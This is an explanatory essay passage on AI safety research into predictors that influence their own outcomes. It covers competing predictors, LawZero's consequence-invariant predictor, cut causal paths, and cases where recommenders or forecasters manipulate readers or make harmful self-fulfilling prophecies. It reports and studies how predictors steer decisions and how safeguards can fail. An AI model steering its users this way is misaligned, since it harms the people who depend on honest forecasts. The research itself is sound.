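Giving a separate forecast for each possible reaction removes one influence path but opens another. In the intensive care example, the risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor scored only on its forecast for the treatment the doctors choose gains by claiming that the extra care is useless.

The problem extends beyond squared error. Hudson builds on a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm, which assumes a single predictor and a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best. Under those conditions, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker gets the option they would really prefer.

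Hudson's remedy is to make two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. For each treatment, the doctors believe whichever predictor gives the most favourable forecast, and they choose the treatment with the lowest forecast risk. The table applies this to two predictors, A and B, with squared error.

| Reports | Doctors' choice | A's score minus B's |
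|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | Extra care | 0 |
| Both claim a 95% risk with care | No extra care | 0 |
| A claims a 95% risk with care, B is accurate | Extra care | −0.5625 |
| A claims a 10% risk without care, B is accurate | No extra care | −0.64 |

If both predictors lie about the care, both benefit equally from the more predictable deaths, and the benefit cancels. Either could then gain 0.5625 by telling the truth, so the shared lie isn't stable. If both are accurate, neither can gain by steering the doctors, because any improvement in predictability would help its rival just as much. Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, where no predictor could do better by changing only its own report. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can guarantee that choice. Competition between forecasting companies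 for the best record would therefore not guarantee it automatically.

The same subtraction would help in the bank run, even without separate forecasts for each reaction. Suppose two forecasters publish q and p, and readers respond to the average, so that the risk of a run is r = 0.2 + 0.35(q + p). The first forecaster's expected score minus the second's is

−q² + p² + 2r(q − p).

The term for unpredictability has disappeared. If both predictors publish the same number, either can gain by changing its own unless that number equals r, which happens at 2/3. Competition therefore leads to the forecast that is accurate after publication, whereas cutting the path leads to 0.3.

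These results assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. This matters because, in the last row of the table, A's false claim leaves the patients without care even though A loses heavily for it, and an honest mistake would have had the same effect. Averaging the predictors' forecasts makes each one's errors less influential, and Hudson proves that with exactly two predictors this still gives the right incentives for many kinds of preference.

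The list of possible reactions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. The predictor can then steer the diner towards a particular dish, which reopens the original influence path. More detail means more options to compare, but Hudson shows that a search that repeatedly halves the options preserves the incentives. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

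Another limitation is that the basic method gives predictors a positive incentive to be accurate only about the option the decision-maker chooses. If the decision-maker chooses at random among several acceptable options, this incentive covers all of them, and the decision-maker doesn't have to risk a disastrous option.

Hudson tested the method in the toy world described earlier, where training that rewarded steering made the forecasts for most actions worse. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the decision-maker's utility both kept rising. A second experiment compared ways of removing steering from models that had already learned it. One method cut the influence path by stopping the training signal from passing through the forecasts' effect on the decision. Training a model to compete against an identical copy worked about equally well, as expected, because the two methods produce almost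 the same training signal. Training it against a slightly different version of itself removed steering faster and more completely. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate version an incentive to get its preferred action chosen. The experiments used invented worlds with eight actions, so they don't show how well competition would work among large models with different information.

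### Keeping published forecasts out of training

All the methods so far start with a reward or score that influence could raise, then change who gets credit for it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the AI safety organisation LawZero want to avoid creating such a score. In July 2026 they proposed what they call *consequence-invariant* training on a fixed body of data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires that no part of training, including the choice between saved versions of the model, reward the predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The aim is for the predictor to give the probabilities that follow, by Bayes' rule, from a broad initial belief and the data.

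LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the aim with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. A predictor that learns only from records of past matches can't affect their results, so its training never rewards such influence.

The predictor can still estimate its own effects. The proposal treats a published forecast as an intervention, so the newspaper could ask for the probability of a run given do(publish q) or do(withhold). If the predictor has learned how readers react, it gives 0.2 + 0.7q for the first and 0.3 for the second. The newspaper therefore gets both the forecast that is accurate after publication and the forecast for a world without readers, whereas a path-specific objective would have supplied only one of them. The predictor needs data from which it can learn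 the readers' reaction. The proposal assumes that the mechanisms at work in the future already appear in the past, and suggests adding small, deliberate experiments in which forecasts affect outcomes.

Ordinary software, which the proposal calls a scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that remains correct after publication, which in the bank run is 2/3. If several forecasts qualify, it chooses among them using explicit rules that people can inspect. A *guardrail* then uses the predictor to compare the risk of a specified harm if the forecast is released and if it is withheld. If release would raise the log-odds of that harm by at least a set threshold, the system gives no forecast.

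For example, suppose the harm is a bank run. Publishing a forecast of 2/3 raises its probability from 0.3 to 2/3, an increase of 1.54 in log-odds. With a threshold of 1 the newspaper prints nothing, and with a threshold of 2 it prints 2/3. The guardrail depends on silence being the safe option, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges. If readers expect a daily forecast and panic without one, the probability of a run might be 0.6 when the newspaper prints nothing. Publishing 2/3 would then increase the log-odds by only 0.29, so the newspaper would print the forecast at either threshold.

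The intensive care unit is a harder test because no forecast there remains correct after publication. The proposal allows the scaffold to publish the forecast that comes closest. A forecast of 70% leads to no extra care and a risk of 90%, so it misses by 20 points. Every lower forecast misses by more, and every higher forecast leads to extra care and misses by at least 50 points. The scaffold therefore publishes 70%, which the uncut predictor would also have published to make deaths more predictable. The guardrail would allow this forecast if the doctors also withheld extra care when they saw no forecast, because release would then add no deaths. The result comes from the scaffold's rule, and nothing in the predictor's training favours it. The designer could avoid it by publishing separate forecasts for patients with and without extra care.

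### What consequence-invariance assumes

A rule against explicitly rewarding consequences is fairly easy to describe, but training might still favour some consequences in less obvious ways. The proposal therefore adds a mathematical condition that training should treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged.

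One of the paper's examples shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor's published probability of an upward step becomes the real probability, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could push the number towards 10 while staying calibrated. Swapping up and down is a permissible relabelling, so a predictor that satisfies the condition must treat −5 as the mirror image of 5. To steer towards 10, it would have to favour upward steps from both 5 and −5, which the condition forbids. But the condition only rules out steering that breaks a symmetry of the world, so the predictor could still steer towards 0 by favouring downward steps from 5 and upward steps from −5.

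Even training that meets this condition could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this to

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because no training signal points towards harm. It doesn't measure either. The argument also leaves out harms that a single mistake could cause, so it says little about a bank run that one bad forecast could start.

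The theorem also assumes that the initial beliefs and the data are neutral, so nobody may have selected the data to make the resulting forecasts harmful. The predictor must also learn to distinguish a fact from a report that somebody asserted it. For this, the proposal relies on a program that labels ordinary text as statements by particular people, but it specifies only what that program must achieve, not how it works. The paper concedes that the invariance condition is hard to verify by observing a predictor's behaviour.

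One objection is that any capable system with a lasting goal, even accuracy, will find it useful to gain influence over the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never selects a predictor for its effects, and that the predictor keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a plan. Another objection is that training might produce a model with goals of its own, which gives good answers for reasons that the training objective doesn't reveal. They reply that such a model would have to distort many safety-related answers consistently, which would raise its training error, and that such models should be rare among those with the same error.

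Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about what a predictor might know but not express. The design makes the predictor explain its answers in ordinary-language statements, each with its own probability, so a false explanation should conflict with the predictor's other beliefs. This covers only knowledge that the predictor can put into words. They accept that beliefs in another form could remain hidden inside the network, and that the problem of eliciting them is not fully solved.

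## What harmful influence can remain once the incentive is gone?

LawZero's case for its predictor depends on what training is likely to produce. The case for a path-specific objective depends on that too, among other things. For a forecaster, it has four premises:

1. The causal diagram contains every route by which a forecast can affect its own score.
2. The baseline doesn't depend on the forecast.
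3. Training produces a system that pursues the objective the designer wrote down.
4. Influence that nothing rewards does little harm.

With a complete diagram and an independent baseline, Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1 guarantees that the objective gives no credit for influence through the cut variables. The guarantee applies only to the objective, not to the trained network or its accidental effects.

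### Routes and baselines

If a designer overlooks a route, such as the one through the lenders in the earlier example, the forecaster will still predict a run with certainty. In use, it would appear to do better than a properly cut forecaster, because its forecast of 1 earns −0.10 on real outcomes, compared with −0.254. The failure would show up on mornings when the newspaper withholds the forecast, because runs would follow on only about 30% of them, although the forecaster had put the risk at 100%.

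Some routes of influence are hard to draw because they start from the forecaster's policy rather than from any single forecast. Carey notes that other players who observe a system's policy and respond strategically may create incentives that a single-agent diagram rules out. Suppose lenders study the newspaper's record, notice that it predicts trouble whenever a bank's cash falls below a certain level, and stop lending at that level whether or not the newspaper prints a forecast. Their response makes runs more predictable even on mornings when the forecast is withheld, so a procedure that compares whole policies could favour one that lenders find easy to follow. Withholding a single forecast wouldn't reveal this influence, because the lenders already know the rule.

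A baseline that depends on the forecast leaves different evidence. When half of the depositors in a survey had already read the forecast, the forecaster gained by understating the risk. The newspaper could move the survey to before publication and retrain the forecaster. If the forecasts then changed more than the news could explain, the old baseline had probably distorted them.

### A system that learned a different objective

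An instrumental control incentive is a property of optimal policies. A trained network may be far from optimal, or it may be very good at optimizing something other than the cut score.

Training only on mornings when the forecast was withheld, like training on an archive of old bank failures, can't show whether the network has learned to report the risk if nothing is published or whatever number will score best against the real outcome. Both rules give 0.3 until the newspaper starts printing the forecasts. A network that learned the second rule then publishes 1, so readers would see an extreme forecast from a network that had seemed reliable in trials.

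It gives some protection to choose the withheld mornings at random, after the forecaster has produced its number. If the forecaster can't tell which mornings these are and outputs 1, it scores −0.70 on them, and training corrects it. The protection ends if the newspaper stops withholding forecasts once it considers the training complete.

The evidence from large models is indirect, because neither source below tests what a network learns from cut scores. In the 2025 loan experiment with *MONA*, the model hid nationality even in the run that accidentally rewarded mentioning it. This was one mistaken run on synthetic applications, so it shows that a model can fail to learn an objective as written, but not how often this happens. LawZero argued in its 2026 proposal that predictors with harmful goals of their own should be rare, but did not measure how rare they are.

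Carey doubts that reading a network's own model of cause and effect would do much yet to settle the matter. He discusses a theorem of Richens and Everitt which implies that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. But real systems adapt to only some changes, and what they have learned may be scattered across thousands or millions of weights. The theorem also concerns the effects of interventions, so it gives no reason to expect that a network has learned the answers to nested counterfactuals, which a path-specific objective often needs.

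Even a correct diagram of one component can mislead. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an *actor-critic* system, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic learns to predict the reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, so the single-agent criterion finds no incentive to control the state of the world. The actor still behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. A bank forecaster built this way would need a critic trained on cut scores, because a critic trained on published mornings would learn the uncut expression 0.4q² − 0.3q − 0.2, and the actor would publish 1.

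### Stability

A forecaster without these faults can still influence its readers. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if influence that nobody had an incentive to exert is unlikely to harm it. They compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for somebody who presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to search for the right spots, but the box stays shut only if nobody presses them by accident.

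People who use the mallet to drive in nails find the grip that works best and keep using it. If that grip happened to press the right spots, the box would open every time, even though they cared only about the nail.

Depositors may be unstable in the same way. Suppose they ignore any forecast below 0.25, but all rush to the bank if it is 0.25 or higher, making a run certain. If the newspaper prints nothing, the risk is 0.3 as before, so the cut forecaster prints 0.3 and causes a run. A forecast of 0.24 would have left the true risk at 0.3 and worsened the forecaster's expected score by only (0.3 − 0.24)² = 0.0036. But the forecaster has no reason to accept even that small loss, because its score treats the readers' reaction as fixed.

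A single case of harm without an incentive is enough to show that a variable is not stable. Proving stability would require ruling out harm from every behaviour that a system might adopt for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no manipulable variable can be completely stable, because by definition some deliberate action would harm it, and a system might take the same action without aiming to cause that harm. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and people have to judge it by observation in a particular setting.

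Observation can also miss rare harm. If 1% of forecasts did serious harm, a series of 300 would still be entirely harmless about 5% of the time. Rare accidents also become likely over enough attempts. Suppose a puzzle box opens only after one particular sequence of ten presses on four panels. A random sequence will almost certainly fail, because there are about 1.05 million possibilities. But if a million people each try one random sequence on their own box, the chance that at least one box opens is about 61%.

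Farquhar and colleagues think stability is most plausible for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. They suggest that most people can think independently while others try to influence them in many directions. This is less reassuring for a forecaster that everybody reads, because a single shared forecast moves all the depositors the same way, whereas the errors of many small newspapers partly cancel.

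### When the best choice is also the harmful one

Suppose a recommender can show a reader article A or article B. The reader clicks on A with probability 0.6, and A shifts their political views by 0.3 on some scale. They click on B with probability 0.5, and B doesn't shift their views. The recommender gets a reward of 1 for a click, and the designer has removed the path through the reader's views from its objective. The recommender shows A, because 0.6 is greater than 0.5 and the shift doesn't affect its score. A penalty of λ times the shift would reduce A's value to 0.6 − 0.3λ, so the recommender would show B once λ exceeded 1/3.

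The cut changes nothing here because A gets the most clicks today even without counting later effects. To see when it helps, suppose the recommender is also rewarded for clicks on tomorrow's article, which the reader clicks with probability 0.4 plus whatever shift today's article caused.

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected click today | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected click tomorrow, with real views | 0.7 | 0.4 |
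| Total without the cut | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Total with the cut | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The cut reduces A's lead from 0.4 to 0.1 but doesn't reverse it. If B's chance of a click today were between 0.6 and 0.9, the recommender would show A without the cut and B with it. In that range, showing A sacrifices clicks today to gain clicks later by changing the reader, and the cut removes the incentive to do that. The cut also makes a penalty easier to set, because λ would only have to exceed 1/3, rather than 4/3, for the recommender to choose B.

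Real recommenders might well face the choice with B at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, is also the content that would radicalise them. The drift in their recommender experiment had a similar cause. A forecaster faces the same problem when a forecast would be accurate if it went unpublished but makes readers overreact once they see it, such as a forecast of 0.3 when depositors panic at 0.25 or above.

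### Variables that move together

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that a system can keep pushing a protected variable in one direction even when it has no control incentive on that variable. They criticise the recommender design of Carey and colleagues, which bases its reward on the clicks users would make if their opinions hadn't changed.

One example is a mobile game that picks each new player's opponent to maximise what the player spends. A player who loses to an opponent with an expensive weapon may overrate the weapon and buy it. The designer wants to prevent this, so they calculate the game's objective as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

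Suppose the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that is no more useful than a plain longsword. Losing to either one teaches the player that swords are useful, and only the ranking differs. With the ranking held fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy one.

If a mace replaces the flashy sword, a player who loses to it overrates maces but also learns something about how to use one. The table adds invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 8 for the mace.

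| Match | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a longsword | Swords | Weapons equal | 5 |
| Against a mace | Maces | Mace better | 8 |
| Against a mace, with the ranking held fixed | Maces | Weapons equal | Never observed |

No player supplies the value in the last row, so the system has to predict it, and two models fit every match in the data. If the system has learned that spending depends on the ranking, it predicts 5 and the cut works. If it has learned that spending depends on skill, it predicts 8 and chooses the mace opponent as before.

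The difficulty comes from *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. If half of the matches use a mace, the player's ranking reveals their skill exactly, and the two variables share one bit. In the sword version, every player learns the same skill, so the variables share none. Armstrong and Gorman expect shared information to weaken this kind of cut in general. More data may help, but the players who fill the missing row could be very unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, ignoring the weapons' power, and the system would then treat every player as if they were that artist.

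Proposition 1 still holds in this example. The diagram still contains a path from the opponent through skill to spending, so the system may have an incentive to control skill. Teaching players to use maces also makes them overrate maces, so the ranking changes as a side effect, but it changes the same way in every match.

One of the criticised paper's authors agreed, in a comment on the post, that a system can still influence a variable without a control incentive. The paper's next version renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The new name makes the theorem harder to misread, but it doesn't change how the system affects the players.

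In another comment, Holtman defended the cut with a case where it works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a reader who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Readers click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them click on every later one. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the system calculates with readers' opinions held fixed, each panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click, so the expected total for five falls to about 0.66 and the system shows cats. As with the two articles, the cut succeeds because the manipulative choice gets fewer clicks at first.

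For the game, Holtman suggests holding the player's skill at its original value as well as the ranking. The system then has no reason to choose the mace opponent in order to change either one. But other variables may also change with the ranking, and each additional one held fixed leaves the system less able to pursue its purpose. Holtman notes that anyone who wanted to fix many of them could more easily pick opponents with a random number generator.

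A bank forecaster could fail in the same way as the game example if the newspaper estimated its cut score from published mornings. Suppose depositors' fear and visits to the bank's website always rise together on those mornings. A model that predicts runs from website visits then fits the records as well as one that uses fear. If the newspaper uses the website model, holding fear at its silent level changes nothing, so the calculated risk remains 0.2 + 0.7q and the best forecast is 1. Mornings when the forecast is withheld remove the ambiguity if the designer is cutting all influence on the outcome, because they show exactly the situation the score requires.

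### Impact incentives

Carey's impact incentive, which covers unintended effects, compares a variable W under two policies. Write W^π for its value under policy π and W^π′ for its value under a baseline policy π′, and let δ measure the distance between the two values. There is an impact incentive on W, with a threshold c above zero, if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W^π, W^π′)] > c.

In the two-article example with the path cut, the only optimal policy shows A. If the baseline policy always shows B and δ is the absolute difference, the expected distance is 0.3, so there is an impact incentive on the reader's views for any threshold below 0.3. If the baseline policy picks an article by coin toss, that policy causes the same shift half the time, and the expected distance is 0.15. There is no control incentive, because replacing the shift with the one that B would cause doesn't change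 the score computed with the path cut.

Carey proves that a diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on W if and only if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to a utility node.

- If the decision can't reach W, then W is the same under every policy and the distance is zero.
- If the decision can't reach the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself.
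- If both paths exist, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let every variable along the paths copy it. The optimal decision is 1, which sets W to 1, but a baseline that always chooses 0 leaves W at 0.

To use the criterion on a system with a cut path, the designer needs a diagram that contains both the real variable and its stand-in. For the recommender, the arrows are:

- article → reader's real views
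- article → clicks in the calculation
- original views → clicks in the calculation.

In the diagram, no path runs from the article through the real views to the clicks, so there can be no control incentive on those views. But there can still be an impact incentive on them, because the article has paths to both the views and the clicks.

This criterion rules out incentives much less often than the one for control. If a decision can't affect the utility, training has nothing to improve. For any other decision, the graph rules out an impact incentive only on variables that the decision can't influence. The graph also doesn't show whether a shift is 0.3 or 0.003. That has to come from data or from knowledge of how readers react.

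### Harm that improves the track record

Data on accuracy can be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital reserves the therapy for patients who, according to a model, will live longest. The model learns from old records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

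An invented example shows how this could go unnoticed. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without the therapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with the therapy and 20% without it. The model predicts 0.7 for the slow-growing group and 0.4 for the fast-growing group. The hospital treats only patients with predictions above 0.5, so survival in the fast-growing group falls from 40% to 20%.

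A common measure of such a model is how often it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. This figure is 0.65 on the old records and rises to 0.75 after the hospital adopts the model, because the untreated patients now die sooner and the two groups are easier to tell apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with two groups, the figure can't fall when a hospital that used to treat everybody stops giving a treatment to the group with the worse prognosis, provided the treatment lowers nobody's chance of survival.

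The model learned from an archive, so nothing in its training rewarded this harm. A path-specific objective wouldn't change its forecasts. If the default is that doctors see no forecast and treat everybody as before, 0.4 is still the best forecast for the fast-growing tumours, and the hospital still withholds the therapy.

Checking calibration, meaning whether 40% of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 survive, would show that something had changed but not whether the change was good. The intensive care forecast of a 90% risk becomes just as inaccurate when doctors act on it and save most of the patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it hasn't changed the outcomes.

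They therefore argue that hospitals can't judge a model by its accuracy and have to consider how using it changes treatment and outcomes. If a hospital withheld the forecast for some patients at random and treated them as before, it would find that 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived, compared with 20% of similar patients whose doctors saw the forecast. The mornings when the newspaper's forecast is withheld allow the same comparison.
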